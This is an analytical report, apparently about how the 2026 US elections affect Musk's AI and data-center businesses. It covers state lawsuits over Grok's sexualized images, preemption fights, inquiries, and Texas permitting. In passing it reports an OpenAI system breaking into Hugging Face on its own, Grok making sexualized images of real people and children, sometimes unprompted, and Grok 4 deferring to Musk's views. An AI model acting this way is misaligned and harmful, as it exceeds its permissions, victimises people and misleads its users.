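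Musk's record on AI regulation is mixed. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and in September 2026 he agreed with other AI executives that development needed to slow down. Two months later he was the largest donor to a party whose president opposed binding rules. He might accept rules that also slowed his competitors, but the politicians he funded were not generally offering them.

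### The fight over state AI laws

The election changed the debate over preemption, the rule that federal law can override state law, more than any other part of the AI debate. Many AI companies want Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national standard. Republicans tried in 2025 to freeze state AI laws for years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from Trump's tax and spending bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He could not cancel those laws himself, so companies that wanted a national standard still needed Congress to pass one.

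The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have given them part of what they wanted. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, Roll Call (2026) reported. The draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which xAI had sued to block in December 2025.

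The draft would have left states free to regulate how people use AI and how companies deploy it. It probably would not have stopped state lawsuits over Grok's sexualized images, because those suits concern what the finished product did.

Industry groups, civil society groups and labor all objected to the draft bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause before introducing the bill as the FRONTIER Act in July. In a statement that Capitol Releases published, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, called the new version the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, preferred uniform standards to separate rules in each of the fifty states.

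Other supporters of regulation still oppose almost any preemption of state laws. In a September 16 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups asked senators for binding standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They wanted federal law to set minimum requirements and let states go further.

From January, if a bill overrides state AI laws and offers nothing in return, Democrats can block it by not bringing it to a vote. They could also offer preemption in exchange for safety rules. OpenAI proposed such a trade in June. Its plan would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then bar states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This kind of deal may have the best chance of getting Trump's signature, since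 he wants to get rid of state AI laws. But it would divide Democrats, many of whom see those laws as the only real constraint on AI companies. If the two sides cannot agree, xAI will continue to face state laws but no new federal law.

### The request for SpaceX's safety records

In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other leading Democrats on House committees wrote to five AI developers: SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. They asked each company to describe its security practices and report any cases in which its AI tools had taken actions their designers did not intend.

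Basu lists the demand for SpaceX's AI safety records among the threats to Musk's empire, but four of Musk's competitors received it too. The immediate concern was OpenAI's technology. In July the company disclosed that one of its AI systems had, on its own, broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, demanded information about OpenAI's systems, but neither addressed those demands to SpaceX.

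A full answer to the October letter could still embarrass xAI. Grok's posts praising Hitler in July 2025 would arguably count as unintended behavior, and records might show what the company knew before the public did. Answering the letter was voluntary, but Lofgren wants to chair the Science Committee, where she could ask the same questions again with a subpoena if the answers were incomplete.

### How New York got SpaceX to testify

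The New York City Council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit and Musk about AI safety on Monday, September 28, 2026, because SpaceX had not answered an invitation to a hearing. Council Speaker Julie Menin had written to the heads of the same five companies between September 15 and 17 to invite them. Meta agreed, while Google and Anthropic declined. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Menin then authorized subpoenas for every company except Meta. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave in over the weekend before the Council could serve them.

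The subpoena ordered Musk or another representative to testify on October 5. The four other companies sent representatives, but SpaceX did not. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also testified, describing a reckless race to build technology that the companies did not know how to control.

Menin called SpaceX's absence a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the Council would go to court. On October 13, the Council announced that SpaceX had agreed to testify, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which cited CNBC.

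At the second hearing, on October 16, SpaceX sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of global government affairs. She said under oath that she did not know about Kim's firing or his allegations. Menin told her that Grok had produced a sexualized image of Menin within seconds, and asked how that could happen if the company had strict controls. Castillo Madrid said the safety team could look into that instance, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, testified about her legal dispute with the company over explicit images that Grok allegedly made of her.

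The Council got a witness 18 days after issuing its subpoena, but it learned little from her. The subpoena let SpaceX choose whom to send, and the company chose someone from government affairs instead of an engineer or a safety manager. A congressional committee could avoid this by naming the witness and demanding documents first.

Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the Council's technology committee, planned follow-up letters and more legislation. Stan described one Council bill that would require an outside party to validate an AI system before any company could sell or use it in New York. Each system would also need a "kill switch" so that a person could turn it off. Another bill would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that the city collects from AI companies. These rules would apply to all the companies, but a broad federal preemption clause could block local laws of this kind.

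### Trump's conversations with Grok

On October 29, news broke that Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia had asked Trump to preserve his conversations with chatbots. The request covers his prompts to Grok, ChatGPT and Claude while carrying out official duties, and the chatbots' answers, according to *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* (Kimmins, 2026). The two Democrats also asked for a briefing by November 11. A White House official replied that the White House preserves all the records the law requires.

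The request stemmed from a *Time* magazine article about a December 2025 Oval Office meeting between Trump and Musk. The magazine reported that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. An unnamed official said that Trump also asked how Venezuelans might react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Grok predicted many would welcome it. The following month Trump ordered the operation that seized Maduro. Raskin and Garcia objected that he had consulted Grok but not Congress.

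This is weak evidence that Grok influenced the decision. American forces were already attacking Venezuelan boats, and Trump presumably had advice from his military and intelligence staff. The conversation could show what he asked and when, but not whether the answer changed his mind.

Raskin and Garcia called the technology "highly manipulable", and Grok's history gives them some grounds. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. If it did the same for Trump, he could have received Musk's views without knowing it, though there is no public evidence that this happened. If the White House refused to hand over the conversations, a committee could ask xAI, which may have its own copies. Trump would probably claim executive privilege.

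### Measures that single out Musk

Congress could not easily write an AI law just for Musk, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. Lawmakers who want to pressure him personally therefore have to rely mainly on investigations. The clearest example is the request for Musk's own records, as well as SpaceX's, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee letter about Starshield. Any law that followed would probably still apply to every company providing similar services to the military.

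General rules could still affect xAI more than its rivals. A company that already employs many safety researchers and publishes its test results on time would have to change little to satisfy an outside assessor. If Kim's account is right, xAI would have to hire people and might have to delay releases.

### The robotaxi bill

Musk's other large AI business, self-driving cars, belongs to Tesla rather than xAI. The federal government sets safety standards for how cars are built, while states mostly decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. Basu reported that Republicans have been working on federal legislation to ease state safety restrictions, and that Democrats now threaten to derail it. The bill would help other robotaxi companies as well as Tesla.

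Democrats can block this bill much more easily than they can pass AI safety rules, because they need neither 60 senators nor Trump's signature to leave it in committee. Tesla would then have to keep expanding state by state. Texas, its home state, is also becoming less friendly to the company. Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor, urged Tesla in 2025 to delay its robotaxi launch in Austin until stronger state rules took effect, but Tesla went ahead that June.

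## State lawsuits over Grok's sexualized images

Within a month of the election, Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico sued Musk's companies over sexualized images that Grok made of real people, including children. The three attorneys general, all Democrats, accuse the companies of presenting Grok as safe while leaving out safeguards that other AI developers use. No court has ruled on the suits. The election probably did not cause them, because officials of both parties had been pressing xAI about the same images since January.

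### How the images spread

xAI launched its image and video tool, Grok Imagine, in the summer of 2025. A "spicy" mode could turn AI-generated pictures into sexualized video clips. On August 15 fifteen organizations led by the Consumer Federation of America called for an investigation. The tool was then part of a separate app that put some obstacles in the way of using real photos, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

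In December 2025 xAI opened image generation and editing to all Grok users, according to Virginia's lawsuit. Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photo, tag @grok and ask it to change the picture, and many people asked it to show the person in less clothing. By January large numbers of realistic fakes had appeared on X, mostly of women, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children.

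The company first stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images, which Virginia says "simply made that generation profitable". On January 14, X then announced technical measures to keep the @Grok account from putting real people into revealing clothing. Virginia says users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website.

### How many images there were

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. Extrapolating from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had generated, it estimated that people used Grok to create and post about 3 million sexualized images on X between December 29, 2025 and January 8, 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports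 that Oregon cites these figures in its complaint, along with the implied rates of 190 sexualized images a minute and one that appeared to depict a child every 41 seconds.

The estimate of 3 million sexualized images is statistically solid. It is about 65% of the 4.6 million total, so roughly 13,000 images in the sample must have counted as sexualized. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 sampled images, so sampling alone gives it a margin of error of around 20% in either direction, and judging a person's age from a picture adds more uncertainty. "Sexualized" is also a much broader category than "illegal", and the 3 million is not a count of real people undressed without their consent.

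Oregon also cites figures from the CyberTipline, the national service to which online companies report suspected child exploitation. xAI and X together filed 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%. The increase is consistent with the state's account, but it is weaker evidence than the sample because the reports cover suspected child exploitation of every kind and can also rise when a company searches more thoroughly.

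### The three suits

| | Virginia | Oregon | New Mexico |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filed | November 23, 2026 | November 23, 2026 | December 1, 2026 |
| Court | State court in Richmond | Multnomah County Circuit Court | First Judicial District Court, Santa Fe |
| Attorney general | Jay Jones (D), elected 2025 | Dan Rayfield (D), elected 2024 | Raúl Torrez (D), elected 2022 |
| Defendants | SpaceX, X, xAI | SpaceX, X, two xAI companies | SpaceX, X, X Payments, two xAI companies, Musk |
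| Statute | Consumer Protection Act | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Unfair Practices Act |
| Penalty for each willful violation | $2,500 | Up to $25,000 under the statute | $5,000 |

All three states also want court orders against further violations and want the companies to give up their profits from the alleged ones.

Virginia focuses on xAI's instructions for Grok. Rankin reported that they told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone underage. Oregon says Grok lacked protections that are standard in the industry, including adequate testing before release, filters on requests and finished images, outside evaluation, and monitoring of the tricks users found to get around the limits.

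New Mexico makes the most specific claims about victims. It says Grok produced dozens of sexualized images of New Mexicans, some of them children, without their knowledge. According to *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026), the state also says employees, testers and users warned xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making such material even when nobody asked for it. *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the state's press release does not date the warnings. A warning from before December 2025 would be much better evidence that the companies acted willfully than one from late January, when they were already tightening the limits.

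### Why the states use consumer law

Consumer protection laws forbid unfair or deceptive trade practices. A company can break them by misstating what its product does or by hiding a known danger, even if selling the product is legal. The states can therefore try to prove that the companies promised protections that did not exist, without having to prove that xAI is responsible for every image a user requested.

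This approach is also meant to avoid Section 230, the federal law that gives websites immunity for their users' posts. States have spent several years developing it against social media companies. In its suit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, New Mexico argued that a claim about how Meta designed its own products is not a claim about what other people posted (Axios, 2025). In March 2026, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had violated the Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times (Fortune, 2026). Torrez has now sued xAI under the same act in the same city.

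The states say the companies concealed how unsafe Grok was but also advertised its permissiveness, and these claims are in tension. xAI marketed Grok from the outset as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems rejected, and it can argue that it deceived nobody by openly selling a "spicy" mode. But the states' laws cover unfair conduct as well as deception, and Oregon calls the companies' practices "unconscionable". Selling a tool that people predictably use to digitally undress their classmates can be unfair even if the company describes the tool honestly.

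The deception claims depend on narrower promises. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and Oregon argues that consumers did not get the protection this implied. But many companies use the phrase, and a judge could read it as a statement of policy instead of a guarantee. X's January 14 announcement was more specific, and Virginia calls X's statements about the January changes "false, deceptive or misleading". But the announcement covered the @Grok account on X, so it could be literally true even if the separate app still made the images. The states would then have to show that it still misled ordinary readers.

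### What the penalties could add up to

New Mexico seeks $5,000 for each willful violation, so the total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. If a court counted each image of a New Mexican, and the "dozens" turned out to be 60, the penalty would be $300,000, which is about what SpaceX's AI segment lost every 15 minutes in early 2026.

A court could instead count each consumer whom a false promise reached. The Meta verdict shows how quickly that kind of number grows: 75,000 violations at $5,000 each came to $375 million, the amount Meta was ordered to pay. The same counts would produce very different totals in the other two states:

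| Violations | Virginia ($2,500) | New Mexico ($5,000) | Oregon (up to $25,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| 75,000 | $187.5 million | $375 million | $1.9 billion |

The Oregon column uses the maximum the state sought when it sued TikTok under the same statute, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rosenblum Sues TikTok for Violating Oregon Consumer Protection Laws*. A judge could award much less.

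Virginia intends to prove the number of violations at trial, but its attorney general has hinted that the number is large, describing the suit as seeking justice for "millions of Virginians" with accounts on X (Virginia Attorney General's Office, 2026). Fines of $2,500 for each of a million accounts would total $2.5 billion, close to the AI segment's revenue for 2025. Courts rarely impose penalties that large, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

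Court orders could matter more to xAI than any money it has to pay. A judge who accepts Oregon's list of missing protections could order the company to add them, and running a safer Grok only in Oregon would be expensive. Three state courts might therefore impose some of the outside testing that Congress is unlikely to require soon.

### New Mexico's other claims

Besides sexualized images, New Mexico's suit alleges that the companies failed to enforce age checks and used children's personal data and photos from X to train Grok, according to The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). These claims do not depend on what users asked Grok to do, and the companies would find it hard to blame anyone else for training data they chose themselves.

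The state also makes a more doubtful claim, that Grok's makers let the chatbot give legal advice without a license. Licensing rules generally apply to someone who advises a client on a particular case, while books and websites may explain the law to anyone. A chatbot falls in between because it answers questions about a user's own situation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do the same, so the claim does little to distinguish xAI's conduct from its competitors', and it could distract a jury from the stronger parts of the case.

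New Mexico is the only one of the three states to sue Musk personally. It will probably have to show that he took part in the decisions himself, since owning or running a company does not normally make a person liable for what it does. The alleged warnings to him are therefore central to that part of the case.

### The company's answer

xAI replied to the Virginia and Oregon suits on the day they were filed. "Protecting children is non-negotiable," its statement began. It called sexual content involving minors abhorrent, whether real or AI-generated, and said such content had no place on X or in Grok. It said the same of explicit images of real people made without their consent.

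The company blamed users, saying that those who tried to make this material with Grok Imagine had deliberately violated its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It said it "acted promptly" when some of them succeeded earlier in the year, tightening the safeguards, which are supposed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. It said it keeps testing and adjusting them as abusers change tactics.

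The company also said that classifiers, programs that sort content into allowed and forbidden, screen every request before Grok makes an image and check every image afterward. It said it acts against the accounts of people who try to break these safeguards and notifies law enforcement. It wants those people prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law" and promised to keep working with the authorities.

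The statement concedes more than Musk did in January, when he said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Musk spoke only of naked children, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted sexualized images, which need not show nudity.

Oregon disputes how much xAI's reports to the authorities helped. It says xAI has submitted more than 135,000 CyberTipline reports since the start of 2025, but investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the rest lacked necessary information. xAI's description of its filters also appears to concern Grok as it worked in November, while the suits depend mostly on how it worked in January. xAI has not said publicly whether it was already screening every request and image then.

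### Blaming the users

The terms-of-service argument is strong against the idea that xAI wanted people to make child abuse images. The company has also sued some users whom it accuses of evading its blocks. But the argument is not a defense against the charge that xAI oversold its safeguards, because prohibiting misuse doesn't make the safeguards as effective as advertised.

It also matters whether xAI could have foreseen the abuse. Dave Sunday, Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, called the users' behavior "all too predictable" and said companies should put safeguards in place before harm occurs, according to his office.

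A ruling in a separate privacy case weakens the argument a little further. A federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. But users don't need to read the terms to know that sexual images of children are forbidden.

### Immunity for content posted by others

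Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A service loses this protection for content it helped to create. Users write ordinary posts on X and X hosts them, so X usually wins lawsuits over them.

Grok is harder to classify because a user supplies a photo and a request, but xAI's model generates the new picture. xAI can argue that Grok is a tool like any photo editor and that the user is the creator. The states can reply that xAI trained the model, decided what it would refuse and generated the image on its own computers. If New Mexico proves that Grok made sexual images without being asked, there would be no user to hold responsible for those images. X has a better claim to immunity when a user downloads a picture and reposts it.

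No appeals court appears to have settled whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) reports that the law's limits could be tested by a suit from three Tennessee teenagers, who say Grok turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. In a fraud case against Meta the same month, a federal judge found a factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to the scam advertisements, according to *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026). That early ruling concerned tools that helped advertisers, whereas Grok creates much more of the content itself.

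Consumer law does not guarantee a way around Section 230 immunity either. In September 2026 a federal judge in California cited Section 230 in dismissing a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe from scams, though the plaintiffs may revise their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. That claim closely resembles the states' theory. The main difference is that outsiders wrote the scam apps, while xAI's own model made the images. But in February a state judge tentatively refused to dismiss California's claims about TikTok's addictive features, Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reported.

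Private plaintiffs may get a ruling before the states do. On September 28, a federal judge declined to pause a proposed class action over Grok's images or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

### Free speech

xAI has already gone to court over free speech, as the plaintiff. Minnesota passed the country's first ban on AI tools that "nudify" real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted speech protected by the First Amendment. Trump's Justice Department filed in support of xAI, Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

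A district judge refused in September to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Some people who dislike the product share xAI's objection. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), for example, criticized the ban for not being narrowly tailored.

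This argument is weaker against the three new suits. Minnesota banned a kind of image, while Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico mainly challenge what the companies told customers and how they built the product. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, and the appeals court's order does not bind courts in any of the three states.

Free speech protections could limit what the states win. An order that Grok must never produce sexualized images of adults would restrict some legal material, such as pictures of fictional people. The law treats images of children differently. The Supreme Court has allowed bans on sexual images made with real children, but in 2002 it struck down a ban that also covered wholly computer-generated ones. It did not decide whether bans can cover altered photos of real children, and lower courts have mostly upheld convictions for those. Courts have also not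 settled whether a chatbot's output counts as anyone's speech.

### Whether the election caused the suits

Government action over Grok's images began long before the vote:

- **January 14, 2026:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).
- **January 23:** Thirty-five attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter. They wanted it to stop Grok from making these images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on X block Grok from editing their content.
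- **March 24:** Baltimore sued xAI under its own consumer protection ordinance, as Stempel (2026), in *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*, reported.
- **August 1:** Minnesota's ban took effect.

The January letter is the best evidence against a partisan explanation. Two Republicans, Sunday of Pennsylvania and Derek Brown of Utah, led it with two Democrats, according to State AG Report. Republican attorneys general from Oklahoma, Kansas, Kentucky and other states also signed. The group acknowledged that other AI systems had similar problems but wrote that Grok "merits special attention", partly because it made the images so easy to produce and spread, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Jones signed for Virginia less than a week after becoming its attorney general, and Oregon and New Mexico signed as well.

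Foreign governments, which had no stake in the midterms, acted just as early. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January, the European Union opened an investigation of X, and Canada expanded its existing one.

The election did not put any of the three attorneys general in office either. Only New Mexico's post was on the ballot in November 2026, and Torrez had held it since 2023. He had sued Meta and Snap years before he sued Musk. Oregon sued OpenAI for about $2 billion on November 17 and sued over Grok six days later, both as part of the same child safety campaign, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October.

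The timing still makes a political motive possible. Virginia and Oregon sued 20 days after the election over events that were ten months old, and relied heavily on news reports that had been public for much of that time. By then Musk had also donated to the Republican Attorneys General Association, which works to defeat Democratic attorneys general like those who brought the suits. They may have waited so that nobody could call the suits a campaign stunt, or they may have needed the time. Oregon's complaint uses SpaceX filings with user figures through March 2026, which it could not have had in January. No public evidence shows that Musk's donations affected the decision to sue.

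So far only Democrats have brought state lawsuits over Grok's images, although many Republicans signed the letter. Texas, whose attorney general is Ken Paxton, did not sign it. A Democrat will succeed Paxton in January.

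## Data centers and the new government of Texas

The election barely affects xAI's existing data centers in Memphis, because few of the officials who decide on them were on the ballot. It matters more in Texas, where SpaceX plans a $24 billion data center at Starbase, its company town on the Gulf coast. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to stop new data center permits, but she does not take office until January 19, 2027. Texas regulators gave the Starbase project's power plant an air permit two months before she takes office.

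### What xAI needs from states and towns

An AI data center needs a large site with the right zoning, water for cooling and as much electricity as a city. If the grid can't supply the electricity soon enough, the company has to generate its own, which usually means burning gas and getting an air permit. States and towns can also offer tax relief, which is worth a lot to a company buying billions of dollars of chips.

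Power is usually the bottleneck. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). At that rate, a one-gigawatt site (1,000 megawatts) would earn at least $10 billion a year, so waiting several years for a grid connection is very expensive. xAI has earned far less than that so far, but the estimate helps explain why the company brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting.

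### The Memphis data centers and their power plant

xAI's two data centers in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, have about one gigawatt of computing capacity between them, according to Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. Colossus 2, where xAI trains Grok, is just north of the Mississippi state line. Its main power plant is just south of it, in Southaven, so Tennessee gets the data center and Mississippi gets the exhaust.

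The plant has grown quickly. In April 2026, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines there, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that court filings in June put the number at 57. Gaffney found that by July state regulators had counted 69 turbines and the capacity was about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes.

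Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no air permits. It considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP disagreed and sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups take polluters to court.

According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a case page by the NAACP's lawyers, the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which form smog, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, each year. The nearest homes are half a mile away. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, about three times as much, from a plant whose capacity had more than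 tripled.

The Trump administration sided with xAI in June, when the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the NAACP was threatening national security "by seeking to shut off the power supply" for military AI, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*. A Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work.

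The court rejected the department's attempt on October 19. On October 30, four days before the election, Judge Debra Brown denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but held that it did not bind her.

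The ruling removes one of xAI's main defenses, but it does not shut down any turbines. The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted ones, require better pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the judge counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or 12% of the daily losses of SpaceX's AI segment in early 2026. A shutdown order would hurt xAI much more, because Colossus 2 depends on the plant. The judge might prefer to give xAI time to get permits, especially since a regulator had told the company it didn't need any.

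Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* reports that Southaven residents have filed a proposed class action, which says the plant's noise has lowered the value of their homes. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney could still hear a constant drone behind it. Akers's *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center* reports that people who live near the Memphis site have also filed a federal class action.

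### Who decides, and whether the election changed them

| Decision | Who makes it | Effect of the November election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air permits in Southaven | Mississippi's regulator, under Governor Tate Reeves (R) | None; the state next elects a governor in 2027 |
| Air permits in Memphis | Shelby County Health Department | None; the county voted in August |
| Large power supplies in Memphis | Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility | Little; the president nominates its board |
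| Air permits in Texas | Texas Commission on Environmental Quality | Gradual, as Hinojosa fills seats |
| Connections to the main Texas grid | The grid operator, ERCOT, and the state utility commission | Gradual, for the same reason |
| City tax break at Starbase | The city of Starbase | None |

Reeves has sided with xAI, urging the court to protect "vital state and national interests" by dismissing the NAACP's suit. Judge Brown, whom voters cannot remove, is therefore probably the most important decision-maker for Memphis and Southaven in the next year.

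### The local votes against data centers

On November 3, as Basu reported, voters opposed data centers in 44 of 45 local referendums. The election encyclopedia Ballotpedia put the tally at 40 of 41, and pollster Alex Lundry's tracker put it at 46 of 47. The counts differ in what they include.

Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, sorted the 47 measures by type:

| What voters decided | Measures | Average vote for restrictions |
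| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory questions on whether they wanted data centers | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rules that did not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| A bond requirement for projects seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

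The votes were less close when the ballot described something concrete. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters overturned the rezoning of 546 acres for data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a hearing for large industrial projects. Only 430 people voted, and the question did not mention data centers, so the result is weak evidence that the town wanted a data center.

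None of these votes took place where xAI has or plans its main data centers. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) lists the ten states where they were held: California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. The votes would affect xAI mainly if it looked for land there. They could even help a company that already has a site in a place that welcomes data centers, because its competitors will have fewer places to build.

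The issue's effect on the elections for Congress is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But in a survey that OpenAI paid for, only 3% named data centers as their most important issue. Half the respondents in that survey were asked how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half were first asked whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% of them went on to say "a lot" or "some". Lundry concludes that voters cared mostly about their bills, and that data centers were the part of the problem they could vote against.

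### Georgia and Ohio

Two other states will have new Democratic governors who promised tougher rules. Keisha Lance Bottoms won in Georgia after campaigning for a statewide pause on data centers. Amy Acton won in Ohio, where Musk had supported Vivek Ramaswamy. Voters there also decided 21 of Lundry's 47 measures. New York had already gone further in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the country's first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind.

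These pledges limit where xAI could expand, but they don't threaten Colossus or Starbase.

### How Abbott paused permits and then resumed them

Greg Abbott had courted data centers for most of his time as governor. He signed a 20-year sales tax exemption for large ones in 2015 and called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. Then rural communities began to object to the projects' use of water and power. In a University of Texas poll in August 2026, 57% of the state's voters opposed a data center in their community and 30% supported one.

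*Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) traced how Abbott changed course in stages. In June he told regulators to make data centers pay for the electrical infrastructure they need. On August 3 he paused new connections to the grid while ERCOT audited planned projects. KUT's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the pause could delay about 300 large data centers but did not cover many others. On September 21 Abbott ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audits were complete.

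*Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reported that two advocacy groups had found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered the pause. Some construction permits had gone through an automated system. The agency suspended 17 of them and made companies apply on paper.

Hinojosa had called the pause a "scam" and predicted that Abbott would lift it the day after the election. He lost, and his office lifted it on November 13, ten days after the election. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information. By then ERCOT had answers from 433 of 465 projects, but it did not plan to publish its findings until December 10. Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) complains that the state restarted permitting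 without telling the public.

### The Starbase data center

One of the first approvals allows SpaceX to build a gas-fired power plant with 35 turbines and about 750 megawatts of capacity for the data center at Starbase. The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) found that SpaceX's application capped nitrogen oxide emissions 1.14 tons below a federal permit threshold. Companies may legally design a plant to stay under a threshold to avoid a stricter review, but a margin that small leaves little room for error.

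The state's other approvals make it less likely that Abbott's order was a favor to Musk, his largest donor of the cycle. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, counted 2.9 gigawatts of gas plants for data centers that the state approved within a few days, and SpaceX's was only about a quarter of that. OpenAI and Anthropic were also hurrying to get permits before the rules changed.

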